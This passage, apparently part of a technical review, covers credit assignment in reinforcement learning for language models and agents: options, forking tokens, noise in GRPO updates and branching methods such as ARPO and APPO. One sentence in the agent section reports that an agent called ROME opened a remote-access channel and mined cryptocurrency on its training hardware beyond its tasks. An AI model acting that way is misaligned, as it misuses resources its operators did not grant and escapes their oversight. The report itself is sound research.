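The swap experiments counted changed tokens, but several tokens can carry out a single choice. Once a model has written "let's use induction", the next hundred tokens may follow almost automatically. Reinforcement learning has a formal way to group such actions, called temporal abstraction, which helps specify when a span of text could count as one decision.

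### Options and semi-Markov decisions

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a course of action an option and define it by three components:

- The initiation set $\mathcal I$ contains the states in which the option can start.
- The policy $\pi$ chooses the actions while the option runs.
- The termination condition $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops when it reaches state $s$.

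An option for opening a door, for example, can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always lasts one step.

A higher-level policy chooses an option, lets it run until it stops, and then chooses the next one. In an ordinary Markov decision process, every action takes one time step. With options, the time between two decision points is a random variable (*When Waiting is not an Option*, 2017), which makes the process semi-Markov. Sutton and colleagues prove that any fixed set of options turns a Markov decision process into a semi-Markov one, so standard semi-Markov planning and learning methods apply.

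Suppose a robot has to walk 1,000 steps through ten rooms and gets a reward only at the end. If every step is a decision, it makes 1,000 decisions. If it has an option that takes it through a room to the next door, it makes 10, perhaps after 80 steps in one room and 130 in the next. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate for an option $o$ as follows:

$$Q(s,o)\leftarrow Q(s,o)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma^k\max_{o'}Q(s',o')-Q(s,o)\Big]$$

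Here $k$ is the number of steps the option took, $r$ is the reward along the way, $s'$ is the state where the option stopped, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. If all estimates start at zero and the robot repeats the same walk, the reward affects the estimate for one more decision with each repetition. It takes 1,000 walks to affect the estimate for the first step, but only 10 to affect the estimate for the first option.

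The reward is still 1,000 steps away. With $\gamma=0.999$, an option of 100 steps multiplies the reward's value by 0.905. Ten such options multiply it by 0.368, exactly as 1,000 single steps would.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the gain on a grid of four connected rooms. When they planned with single moves, accurate values spread by one cell per pass. With options that led to the doorways, all values were accurate after two passes. But options that are too coarse can exclude the best solution. When the researchers moved the goal from a doorway to the middle of a room, a learner with only the doorway options did worse in the long run than one with single moves, because it reached the goal only by accident.

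### Three meanings of "horizon"

Researchers often use "horizon" to mean the number of steps to the reward. For instance, *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines it as the token budget of a response. *Action abstractions for amortized sampling* (2024) calls the typical number of steps to a reward "depth" and names two other properties that affect credit assignment, the number of rewards along the way and the number of routes to a reward.

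The decision horizon counts only consequential choices, whereas the distance credit must travel is the number of decisions, consequential or not, that the learner makes between a choice and the reward.

For example, suppose the answer to a 1,000-token solution depends only on the method, which the first token determines, and on one later digit. The table compares a learner that treats every token as an action with one that chooses among options of about 100 tokens each:

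| Meaning of "horizon" | Tokens as actions | Options as actions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the reward | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Consequential choices | 2 | 2, or 1 if the option always gets the digit right |
| Decisions after the first one | 999 | 9 |

Multi-step options shorten the distance over which credit must be assigned, but they leave the number of steps unchanged. They reduce the number of consequential choices only if the choices within each option are reliably right. If an option sometimes produces a wrong digit, the reward varies for a reason the higher-level policy cannot control.

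Since GRPO gives every token the same advantage, a long distance between a decision and its reward mainly adds noise from other random choices. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 tokens choose a course of action, 190 choose between two equally good wordings, and 800 are as certain as the ending of "denominator". If the fork probability is 0.5 for each of the first 200 tokens and 0.002 for each of the other 800, the three groups contribute 5, 95 and 1.6 to the expected squared push on the model's scores. A learner that chose only the courses of action would keep the 5 and avoid the other 96.6, about 95% of the total.

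If the model were also nearly certain of its wording, the total would be only about 7, and options would remove little because token-level training would already be close to a problem with 10 decisions. Options therefore reduce GRPO's noise mainly when the text between the choices varies in ways that don't matter.

### When the text between two forks counts as an option

The formal definition of an option doesn't require it to succeed at anything, so almost any span of text could qualify. To count as one decision, a span should reliably carry out the chosen course of action and stop at a recognizable point, and the learner should choose whole spans and assign credit to each as a unit.

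A model asked for the sum of the squares of the roots of $x^2-6x+4=0$ might write: "By Vieta's formulas, the roots add up to 6 and multiply to 4. The sum of their squares is $6^2-2\cdot4=28$." It could also use the quadratic formula, which gives the roots $3\pm\sqrt5$ and the squares $14\pm6\sqrt5$. Or it could mistakenly square the sum of the roots and stop there, which gives 36.

**Reliability.** If the model first chooses a course $o$ with success probability $Q(s,o)$, the variance of the reward splits into two parts:

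$$V(1-V)=\mathrm{Var}_o\big[Q(s,o)\big]+\mathbb E_o\big[Q(s,o)\,(1-Q(s,o))\big]$$

The first part comes from the choice of course and the second from everything that happens while the model carries it out. Here are two cases with invented success rates and even odds between the courses:

| Courses | Success rates | Variance from the choice | Variance from the execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vieta's formulas or the quadratic formula | 98% and 70% | 0.020 (15%) | 0.115 (85%) |
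| Vieta's formulas or squaring only the sum | 98% and 0% | 0.240 (96%) | 0.010 (4%) |

In the first case, most of the variance comes from mistakes with the square roots. A learner that treated the quadratic formula as one indivisible action could learn to avoid the formula, but not to carry it out better. In the second case, the result is almost settled once the model has chosen, so the rest of the solution can count as part of that decision.

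An option needs a recognizable stop. The Vieta solution could be one option that ends at "28" or two options that each end with a sentence. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) points out that the changes in success probability add up to the same total however one divides the step, so credit can't be used to choose between them.

*RREDCoT* (2026) divides reasoning into segments at keywords, or by repeatedly merging the neighboring segments with the lowest total entropy. The merging stops at a chosen number of segments, so that number doesn't measure how many decisions the model made. Merging also requires a finished response, so it can't serve as a termination condition, which has to work while the model is still generating.

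Ending an option at the next fork is no clearer, because the option's length depends on how forks are defined. If forks are the top 20% of tokens by entropy, an average of only four tokens lie between them, which is too short for most courses of action. If forks are pivotal tokens, many responses contain none, and each of those responses would be a single option.

A good stopping rule must also allow changes of plan. Sutton and colleagues prove that a policy can do better by interrupting an option whenever switching has a higher expected value than continuing. If the model writes $6^2-4=32$ and then "wait", it interrupts its calculation in much the same way.

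GRPO satisfies neither part of this condition, because the model samples each token separately and GRPO trains the model on each one, even when the token is "By" and "Using" would have worked just as well.

*MA-RLHF* (2024), a method for learning from human preferences, treats sequences of tokens as single "macro actions" and estimates values for whole sequences, so it has fewer values to estimate. But the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient still includes noise from every random choice of wording. To remove that noise, the learner would need a single action that means "use Vieta's formulas" however the model phrases it.

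### Reinforcement learning over internal controllers

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) built such actions for small models that predict movements instead of text. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* uses two environments. In one, an agent has to step on colored cells in a 7-by-7 grid in a given order. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot has to do the same on a smaller grid by controlling its eight joints. The reward is 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise, and stepping on a wrong color ends the attempt.

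The method has three stages:

1. A base model learns to predict the next movement from recordings of expert agents. The recordings do not contain the experts' goals.
2. The researchers freeze the base model and train a second network, the metacontroller, to influence it. The metacontroller produces a matrix $U$ that changes the base model's activations $e$ halfway through the network, $e\leftarrow e+Ue$. A learned switch determines at each step whether to keep this internal controller or replace it.
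3. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to choose the controllers. It outputs a code of eight numbers each time the switch opens, and the base model makes all the movements in between.

Each controller, together with the base model, acts as the policy of an option, and the switch is the option's termination condition. The recordings had no subgoal labels, but the switch opened almost exactly when the expert moved to a new subgoal.

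The new tasks were longer than those in the recordings. On the grid, the agent had to visit 12 colors instead of 6. The published task lists also show that the recordings contained none of the transitions between subgoals that the new tasks required.

| Method | Success at the start | Result after a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single movements (a variant of GRPO) | About one in a million | Failed to learn |
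| Controllers, with a new one at every step | High | Failed to learn |
| Controllers trained together with the base model | Close to zero | Failed to learn |
| Controllers with the learned switch | Highest | High success rate |

Learning from single movements failed because only about one attempt in a million earned a reward. The controllers make the search much smaller. The 12 colors form six subgoals, and each subgoal is one of four fixed pairs of colors. If the model always reached its subgoals, choosing pairs at random would produce the right order about once in $4^6=4{,}096$ attempts.

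The run with a new controller at every step is better evidence about credit assignment. It succeeded often at the start, so it had rewards to learn from, but it still failed to improve. The comparison doesn't fully isolate credit assignment, because the researchers also disabled the switch while training the metacontroller, which may have made the controllers worse in other ways.

Kobayashi and colleagues explain the difference with a calculation for a single controller with code $z$. If the learner trains through the individual movements, its gradient estimate contains

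$$r_T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_z\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,z),$$

and noise accumulates with every movement. If the learner treats the code as the action, the estimate contains only $r_T\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the random part of the code. That noise doesn't grow with the number of movements, but it does grow with the number of dimensions in the code. The method therefore needs a compact set of abstract actions.

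The individual controllers were less reliable than the final success rate might suggest. When the researchers collected codes that had led the robot to a blue cell and activated them midway through other attempts, the robot reached one 36% of the time, compared with 23% without them. These codes came from random samples, and reinforcement learning evidently found better ones.

### What unused abstractions mean for token-level training

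The base model already represented the subgoals before any reinforcement learning, and linear classifiers could partly decode them from its activations. When the researchers trained the base model and the metacontroller together instead of freezing the base model, the switch usually opened only once, at the beginning, so the useful divisions came from pretraining. Reinforcement learning on single movements still failed with the same pretrained model. A model can therefore contain useful abstractions that don't shorten the learning problem, because the learner doesn't explore or assign credit at that level.

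The total failure of the single-movement learner probably doesn't carry over to language models, since RLVR usually starts with a model that already solves some of its training problems. A single token can also commit a model to a method, such as when it writes "subtract" instead of "count", whereas moving up one cell doesn't commit an agent to a goal. Token-level sampling therefore already explores different methods to some extent. The argument about noise applies better to language models, because choices of wording add noise to GRPO's updates.

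Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and controlled, and they leave reasoning in language models to future work. One obstacle may be the data, since the metacontroller found better abstractions when the expert recordings were closer to optimal, and chains of thought contain many false starts and corrections.

### Learned options for reasoning

In *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose replacing a language model's written reasoning with options. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on problems with worked solutions. The model learned to compress each solution into a sequence of codes drawn from six learned vectors, and to reconstruct the reasoning and the answer from that sequence. For a new problem, it samples the codes from the question alone and generates the answer from them.

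They also prove that solving the simplified, abstract problem is as good as solving the original one if the simplification preserves all rewards and transitions. They did not test whether the learned codes meet this condition, and the results suggest that they often lose information:

| Benchmark | Trained on written reasoning | Trained on answers only | Learned options |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSense (logical reasoning) | 68.2% | 74.9% | 78.1% |
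| GSM8k-Aug (word problems) | 60.8% | 28.7% | 37.5% |
| GSM-HARD (larger numbers) | 15.8% | 6.8% | 15.6% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 66.7% | 44.1% | 31.3% |
| MultiArith (several calculations) | 99.3% | 69.2% | 62.5% |

The options did best on the logic test but far worse than written reasoning on most of the arithmetic tests. On SVAMP and MultiArith, they also did worse than training on answers alone. The paper calls the options' 15.6% on GSM-HARD the best score, but its table gives 15.8% for written reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning only for simulated robots, so the language results don't show whether options make it easier for a model to learn from rewards.

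In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to choose how many actions to carry out before observing the environment again. At each decision, the model plans up to eight actions and carries out the first one, two, four or eight. The number of decisions per attempt is limited. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In one example, the model observed again right after a risky push, then carried out longer sequences of safe moves.

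The experiments covered seven test settings across two puzzles and two text-based environments. The method beat the best version with a fixed number of actions by 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points while making fewer decisions. On Sokoban, where the gain was smallest, it also reduced the average number of moves from 40.4 to 30.1. The fixed-length versions used the same trained model, so a model trained specifically for one length might have come closer.

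The learned timing also beat rules for looking again when the model's entropy was high, even though those rules used the entropy threshold that gave the best test results. So uncertainty about the next action was not the best guide to when a new decision was needed.

Li, Yang and colleagues note that options in the original sense can respond to each new state, whereas their model carries out its chosen actions without observing the states in between. Their model also outputs actions without a chain of thought. A model writing a chain of thought always takes in its latest token, so it can't similarly choose when to observe again. A version for reasoning would have to learn which spans of its own text to treat as single actions.

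## Decision points in agents that act over many turns

The evidence on forks comes mostly from single responses to mathematics problems. In each turn, an agent writes reasoning and an action, such as a search query or a command, and the environment returns an observation, such as a web page or an error message. A coding agent may take 60 turns to fix one bug, and it may get a reward only if the final tests pass.

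### What the environment changes

The model doesn't choose the observations it receives. In the usual treatment, described in *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026), observations influence what the model writes next, but training doesn't adjust their probability. They can still determine what the agent does. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a trained agent called a tool again in the next turn after 11.9% of successful first calls and 89.4% of failed ones. The median length of further text was 107 tokens after a success and 2,048 after a failure. Harder problems probably cause both more failed calls and longer responses, so the failures may not explain the whole gap.

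Observations also use up part of the budget for consequential choices. *TreeHCA* (2026) defines the value of a turn's reasoning and action as the chance of success averaged over the observations that could follow. The change in success probability caused by an observation is therefore zero on average, just like the change caused by a token, and Zhao and colleagues' proof extends to agents:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\nu_t]+\sum_k\mathbb{E}[\omega_k]=V_1(1-V_1)$$

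Here $\omega_k$ is the variance in success probability due to observation $k$. Suppose a search returns a useful page half the time, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time with the page and 20% without it. The observation accounts for 0.09 of the available 0.25. Agents with hundreds of turns are therefore also limited to an average of about six even choices of ±0.2 per attempt.

A model can abandon a mistaken line of reasoning by writing "wait", but this doesn't undo any changes an agent has already made to its environment. In an example from *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), an agent that moves a file in the first turn has to look for it in the new location in later turns. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives agents a tool that returns them to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The tool works only where the environment can restore that state, so it can't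 reverse actions such as sending an email.

An irreversible action may also have no effect on the reward. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent called ROME, describes the agent opening a remote-access channel to an outside address and using the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, neither of which its tasks required. Such actions can do serious harm and still have a forking value near zero.

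Self-correction can also come too late. *PIVOT* (2026) examined failed travel-planning runs by having a model resume them from intermediate steps. In the 20 cases with a label, the error became irrecoverable mid-run in 14, at the first step in four and at the last step in two. The exact positions are uncertain, because a single resumed attempt came within one step of the majority label in only 63% of cases.

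### Entropy after tool calls

In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (ARPO), Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured token entropy in agents that used a search engine or a Python interpreter. In the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, entropy rose sharply and exceeded its level early in the response. It rose more after search results than after Python output. They suggest that entropy rises because text from outside differs from the model's own reasoning, and that it rises more after searches because search results are more varied than the numbers Python returns.

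ARPO uses the rise in entropy to decide where to explore:

1. The model begins several separate attempts at a question, and the algorithm records the entropy of their first tokens.
2. After each tool result, the model writes a few more tokens, and the algorithm calculates the normalized change in entropy, $\Delta H_t$.
3. If $P_t=\alpha+\beta\,\Delta H_t$ exceeds a threshold, the model writes additional continuations from that point.
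4. Tokens before the branch in effect get the average advantage of its continuations, while tokens after it get the advantage of their own continuation.

Its successor, AEPO, addresses a weakness in this rule. In *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that 56.5% of high-entropy tool turns in ARPO were consecutive, with up to six in a row. As a result, 93.4% of the branches fell on one to three attempts per batch. An agent may remain uncertain about one question for several turns, so the number of uncertain turns can exceed the number of separate decisions.

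AEPO multiplies the branching score by $1-0.2\,l$, where $l$ is the number of consecutive high-entropy branches so far. After three such branches, the score falls to 40% of its original value. AEPO also divides the sampling budget between new attempts and branches according to whether the question or the tool results cause more uncertainty.

ARPO was tested on 13 benchmarks and AEPO on 14. The table compares both methods with GRPO and with APPO, a later method that can branch anywhere in the text. The first two rows are averages over ten mathematics and question-answering benchmarks. GAIA tests whether an agent can find information and solve practical problems.

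| Model and test | GRPO | ARPO | AEPO | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten benchmarks | 51.1 | 55.3 | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ten benchmarks | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GAIA | 32.0 | 38.8 | 45.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, GAIA | 36.9 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 |

The GAIA percentages are consistent with a test of 103 questions, so the four methods answered 38, 45, 49 and 48 questions correctly with the 14B model. ARPO also beat DAPO and another method that samples only whole attempts, and it used about half as many tool calls in training as GRPO.

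The control experiments give stronger evidence for branching than for using entropy to choose where to branch. With a budget of 16 attempts, ARPO did best when it started eight from scratch and used the rest for branches, and much worse when it started all 16 from scratch. Accuracy peaked at a moderate entropy setting and fell at the highest one. Neither test compares branching at uncertain tool calls with branching at randomly chosen ones. AEPO also changed the clipping rule and added entropy to the advantage, so we can't attribute its gains to better branching alone.

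### Uncertain tokens away from the tools

*APPO* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the most uncertain tokens were spread throughout the reasoning rather than concentrated at tool calls. This is compatible with the rise in entropy that ARPO uses. For example, if 150 tokens of a 3,000-token attempt come shortly after tool results, and 40% of these are highly uncertain compared with 20% of the rest, then 60 uncertain tokens are near the tool results and 570 are elsewhere.

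They also branched from tokens with different entropies and found that higher entropy did not consistently lead to more varied outcomes. Some of the high-entropy tokens were words such as "verify", but others were rare nouns such as "november". APPO therefore multiplies entropy by a measure of how much the latest updates have raised the probability of the text that follows. This measure reflects what training currently favors, so it is only a proxy for the effect on success.

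Using entropy alone in place of this score lowered the average on five question-answering benchmarks from 58.1% to 56.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.9% to 57.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. With entropy alone, Qwen still scored 3.6 points higher than with ARPO, so two thirds of APPO's lead over ARPO with this model came from its other changes, such as branching away from tool calls and adjusting the advantage.

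Other methods also focus on tools but act at different points. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards uncertainty only at the most uncertain positions after tool results. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) branches at the tool call, and only if every attempt that used a tool has failed.

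### Credit for whole turns

A turn is a natural unit for assigning credit because the environment responds only to completed actions. *Let It Flow* divides a run into "interaction chunks", each running from one interaction with the environment to the next and usually ending in a tool call. It treats each chunk as one action, on the grounds that most tokens have no external effect. But such a token can still determine which command the agent runs, so a chunk may contain several consequential choices.

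Methods differ in how they estimate a turn's credit. *From Outcomes to Steps* trains a critic to predict the success probability after each interaction and uses the changes in that probability as credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) branches from a shared state to estimate how much more likely one action is to lead to success than another.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses a method that first assigns credit to each action and then distributes it over the action's tokens. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the method's lead over uniform credit grew from 0.4 percentage points in runs of up to five actions to 5.6 points in runs of at least 21. Short runs left less room for improvement, but the share of failures the method eliminated also grew, from about 7% to 32%. This is consistent with uniform credit becoming noisier as runs get longer,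 though the result comes from a single seed.

Step-level credit can also be wrong. In *BLPO* (2026), picking up the object the task required and selecting the requested size in an online shop both received negative credit. Comparing these actions with ones that serve the same purpose in other tasks made their credit positive.

### Subgoals that end too soon or last too long

Some agents group turns under a written subgoal, such as "heat the object", which acts much like an option. In HiPER, one such system, the model decides at every turn whether to keep or switch its subgoal and then chooses an action. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found that on more than half of all turns HiPER switched away from a subgoal after a single turn, and that at other times it kept a subgoal for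 too long.

Their method, STAC, adds two penalties to the advantage $\bar A_t^b$ that HiPER gives the decision to keep or switch:

$$\hat A_t^b=\bar A_t^b-0.1\,\mathbb{1}[\text{switch},\,d_t<2]-0.1\,\mathbb{1}[\text{keep},\,d_t\ge 8]$$

Here $d_t$ is how many turns the current subgoal has lasted. The first penalty discourages switching after one turn, and the second discourages keeping a subgoal for eight turns or more. The upper limit comes from dividing the maximum of 50 turns by the average number of phases in a solved task. The general method is a constrained optimization that could adjust the penalties to meet a target, but the experiments kept them fixed.

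| Model and benchmark | GRPO | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 37.5% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop (online shopping) | 44.7% | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 7.8% | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.6% | 1.8% | 17.6% |

On ALFWorld with the Qwen model, premature switches fell from 55% to 7% of turns, and the average subgoal length rose from 1.7 to 4.0 turns. Success rose most on tasks with two objects to fetch and place, from 23% to 81%. Using only the penalty for premature switching raised overall success to 89.2%, while using only the penalty for late switching left it at 84.1%, about the same as HiPER. Stronger penalties further reduced both premature and late switching but lowered success.

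The 8.1-point gain on ALFWorld has an interval of 0.2 to 16.0 points, with three seeds per method. The comparison also turned off HiPER's penalties for keeping a subgoal, and tuning those might have recovered some of the gain. One HiPER run reached 81.2% success although only 1.6% of its output still had the required structure, so an agent can perform well without a working hierarchy of subgoals, at least on these tasks.

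### Success probability over an agent's run

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated success probabilities for a coding agent that used Qwen3.6-27B. The agent attempted 150 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark eight times each, with a limit of 100 steps. On 105 problems, all eight attempts had the same outcome, which suggests that few of the agent's likely choices there would have changed the result.

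The researchers selected 47 failed runs on problems that the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts. They restored the files to their state after selected steps and had the agent continue from there, eight times at first and up to 32 times around the largest drop. This took an average of 331 continuations per run.

They called a failure a cliff if one drop accounted for at least half of the total loss in success probability, and erosion otherwise. There were 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. A weaker agent using Qwen3.5-9B had 20 cliffs and 40 erosions, but 58% of its continuations ran out of steps, so its curves partly reflect the shrinking step limit. Ko and colleagues' cliff tokens require a drop of at least 0.18, whereas a cliff here can be a drop of only 0.13 if the run starts with a success probability of 0.25.

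The largest drop in success probability typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the first edit to the code. In one case, a search command led the agent to the wrong part of the program. Nine of 32 continuations from before the command succeeded, and none of 32 from after it did. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop. From then on, the success probability stayed below 0.15 with 95% confidence at each measured point. In 30 runs with a suitable restart point, fresh attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

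Four language-model judges read the transcripts, but only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest measured drop in success probability. Some of the mismatch is measurement error, since the measurement procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time in simulations. But the measured success probability didn't fall at about two thirds of the steps the judges named.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives evidence that training changes choices throughout a run. The base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions about the same probability as its own. Over a whole successful run by the trained agent, however, the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's reached about 228, compared with 26 for the base model's successful runs. Many small changes can therefore make a successful run much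 more likely. Some of these changes are only in wording, so we can't tell from the ratio how many affected the outcome.

None of these studies counts the consequential decisions in a long agent task. Shen, Tang and colleagues looked only for the largest drop in failed runs, rather than every rise and fall across failed and successful runs. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues counted an average of 5.6 phases in solved ALFWorld tasks and 4.6 in WebShop tasks, but each phase is a subtask in which an agent may make several such decisions or none.

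Counting the decision points in a run would require estimating the probability of success after every step. With 64 continuations per step, a typical 61-step coding run would need about 3,900 continuations, 12 times as many as Shen, Tang and colleagues used. Even if the probability stayed near 0.5 throughout the run, chance alone would produce one or two apparent changes of 0.2 or more. The count would also miss choices within the reasoning that led to each action, because it would only compare whole steps.

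## The argument from few forks to a short horizon, premise by premise

If only a few tokens in a response involve real decisions, learning from a single reward may be much easier than the length of the response suggests. The full argument has five steps:

1. Few positions in a response offer a real alternative to the token the model writes.
2. Only at those positions does the choice affect the outcome.
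3. The text between them reliably carries out what the model chose.
4. Reinforcement learning therefore faces a few decisions per response, not thousands.
5. This explains why rewards that come only at the end can train language models, although they failed to train agents that started from nothing.

Wang and colleagues supply much of the first half of the argument. They treat high-entropy tokens as determining the direction of the reasoning and attribute nearly all of the gains from RLVR to them. Kobayashi and colleagues supply part of the second half, arguing that abstract actions simplify credit assignment because they shorten the policy's effective horizon.

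### Few positions offer a real alternative

This premise is well supported. About half the tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and fork probability fell with entropy rank in all eight models that Zhao and colleagues measured.

A small share of the tokens in a long text can still leave the model a lot of freedom. Zhao and colleagues' averages for each entropy band imply about 0.37 nats per token in the correct responses of Qwen3-8B-Base. Over 800 tokens, that is as much uncertainty as 430 tosses of a fair coin. The 160 most uncertain tokens account for about 72% of it and average 1.3 nats each, almost as much as a choice among four equally likely words.

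A defender can reply that most of this freedom concerns wording, and that "so" and "thus" are not real alternatives. That is probably right, but it changes the first premise by making "real" mean "affects the answer". Entropy doesn't measure that, so the first premise is now only as well supported as the second.

### Only there does the choice affect the outcome

The forking value of a position can't exceed half its fork probability, so no near-certain token can contribute much to the variance of the reward by itself. Zhao and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how closely different token weightings match the measured forking values. In correct responses, equal weights for all tokens scored 0.21, and equal weights for the top 20% by entropy scored 0.40. Putting all the weight on the top 0.25%, about two tokens per response, scored 0.35. The intervals are wide (0.17 to 0.52 for the two tokens),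 but a handful of positions seem to matter far out of proportion to their number.

Reinforcement learning compares only what the model tries, which answers the objection that a solution also depends on tokens the model was sure of. If a solution contains "7 × 8 = 56", changing the 6 to a 4 will probably ruin it, however certain the model was. But if the model never writes the 4, no reward depends on the difference, so there is nothing to learn at that position.

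The reply works for a single update but less well for a whole training run, because the set of live alternatives changes. DAPO's upper clipping range of 0.28 lets a token's probability grow by a factor of about 1.28 per round of sampling. A token that starts at 1% can therefore reach 50% in about 16 rounds if it keeps earning rewards. This may explain why *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO had reversed some of the base model's confident choices. The second premise is roughly true of what the reward can teach the model at a given point in training, but it doesn't identify a fixed set of tokens on which the task depends.

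### The text between forks carries out the choice

*Sparse but Critical* provides good evidence for this premise. Even the first few borrowed tokens measurably raised the base model's accuracy, although it generated the rest of the response itself. The base model could evidently continue from a start it would not have generated.

Mistakes at the certain tokens also seem unlikely to ruin an answer. In Zhao and colleagues' more detailed measurement, the least uncertain 40% of tokens accounted for less than 1% of the forking value in correct responses and about 3% in wrong ones. These shares would be larger if such mistakes often ruined answers.

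Those responses were only about 800 tokens long, though, and small risks add up over longer ones. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a fatal slip, its entropy would be about 0.001 nats, so no threshold would mark it as a fork. A response of 800 tokens would avoid all such slips 92% of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens would do so only 37% of the time. In the longer response, nearly all the variance in the reward could come from execution.

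Models reduce this risk by repairing some of their errors, as Qwen3-4B did after writing "But wait". Developers can reduce it further by excluding unlikely tokens from sampling. Zhao and colleagues did so in testing, with a top-p cutoff of 0.7, but they trained on responses sampled from the full distribution, where slips remain possible. The third premise is therefore well supported for short responses but largely untested for the long ones that made the horizon look like a problem.

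### How many decisions are left

Even if the first three premises hold, the number of decisions depends on what researchers count:

| Count | Length of response | Per 1,000 tokens | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,400 | 12,200 tokens | 200 | The most uncertain 20% of tokens, applied to the average 2024 AIME response of Wang and colleagues' 32B model |
| 280 | About 3,600 tokens | 78 | Changed tokens that gave the base model the accuracy of its DAPO-trained version |
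| 38 | About 1,000 tokens | 39 | Changed tokens that gave the same base model the accuracy of its SimpleRL version |
| 2 | About 800 tokens | 2.5 | The most uncertain 0.25% of tokens, where the average fork consequence is about six times as high as in the rest of the top 20% |

The largest count is 1,200 times the smallest. Response length accounts for a factor of 15, and the remaining factor of 80 comes from the definitions.

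Wang and colleagues chose the 20% share, so a response of any length would have a fifth of its tokens on the list. The two swap counts measure how far a trained model has moved from its base. They come from the same base model and problems, but differ because DAPO changed the model more than SimpleRL did, so neither can be the number of decisions in a problem. A swap count also leaves out every decision on which the base and trained models already agree.

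The figure of two also depends on a chosen cutoff, since 0.25% was the narrowest band that Zhao and colleagues measured. The tokens in that band hold only about 7% of the total forking value, so about 93% of what the reward depends on lies in other tokens.

The variance budget limits large decisions to an average of at most 6.25 even choices of ±0.2 per response. But every uncertain token adds noise to the GRPO update, whether or not the choice matters. Over 800 tokens, the fork probabilities that Zhao and colleagues measured add up to about 100 in correct responses and 180 in wrong ones. An even split between two words adds 0.5, so the noise equals that of about 200 or 360 even splits, provided that the updates at different positions are uncorrelated. For GRPO, the certainty of most tokens therefore shortens the problem by a factor of two to four compared with 800 even splits, which is useful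 but not enough to reduce thousands of decisions to a handful.

A learner with access to the forking values could remove most of this noise. The fourth step is therefore a more accurate description of what a better method might achieve than of what GRPO does.

### Thirty-eight choices and 1.6 bits

The number of decisions is also a poor measure of how hard a task is. In the SimpleRL experiment, the base model succeeded in 8.2% of its attempts. If the 38 changed tokens had been two-way choices with even odds, and a correct answer had required all of them to be right, its chance of success would have been $2^{-38}$, or about 1 in 275 billion.

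The swaps are evidence against explaining the gap by supposing that the base model usually makes the right choice. That explanation fits the success rate, since a 93.6% chance at each of 38 required choices would also give about 8.2%. But the SimpleRL model supplied tokens at 75 positions per response, and at 38 of them, about half, the base model had drawn a different token. If every such difference had led to a wrong answer, the base model would almost never have solved a problem. So for most of these choices, either several tokens must lead to a correct answer or the model must be able to make up for a poor choice later.

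The improvement itself is small when expressed as selection. Imagine a filter that keeps all of the base model's correct responses and discards 73% of the wrong ones. The share of correct responses rises from 8.2% to 25%, and about one response in three passes the filter. The filter therefore has to supply

$$\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.082}\approx 1.6\text{ bits}$$

of selection, where one bit halves the number of responses. Raising the success rate to DAPO's 44% takes 2.4 bits. DAPO's gain required about seven times as many changed tokens as SimpleRL's, but only one and a half times as many bits.

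These are averages over 30 problems, and individual problems may need far more bits. No filter could improve the base model's score if it always solved two or three problems and never solved the rest, but that extreme is unlikely. The smaller base model that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged only 10% accuracy on its AIME problems but solved 61.6% of them at least once in 256 attempts. Raising a success rate of one in 256 to certainty takes eight bits, which is still far fewer than 38.

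The next table keeps the number of choices at 38 and the odds even, and varies only how many have to be right:

| Right choices required | Chance of success | Bits needed for certain success |
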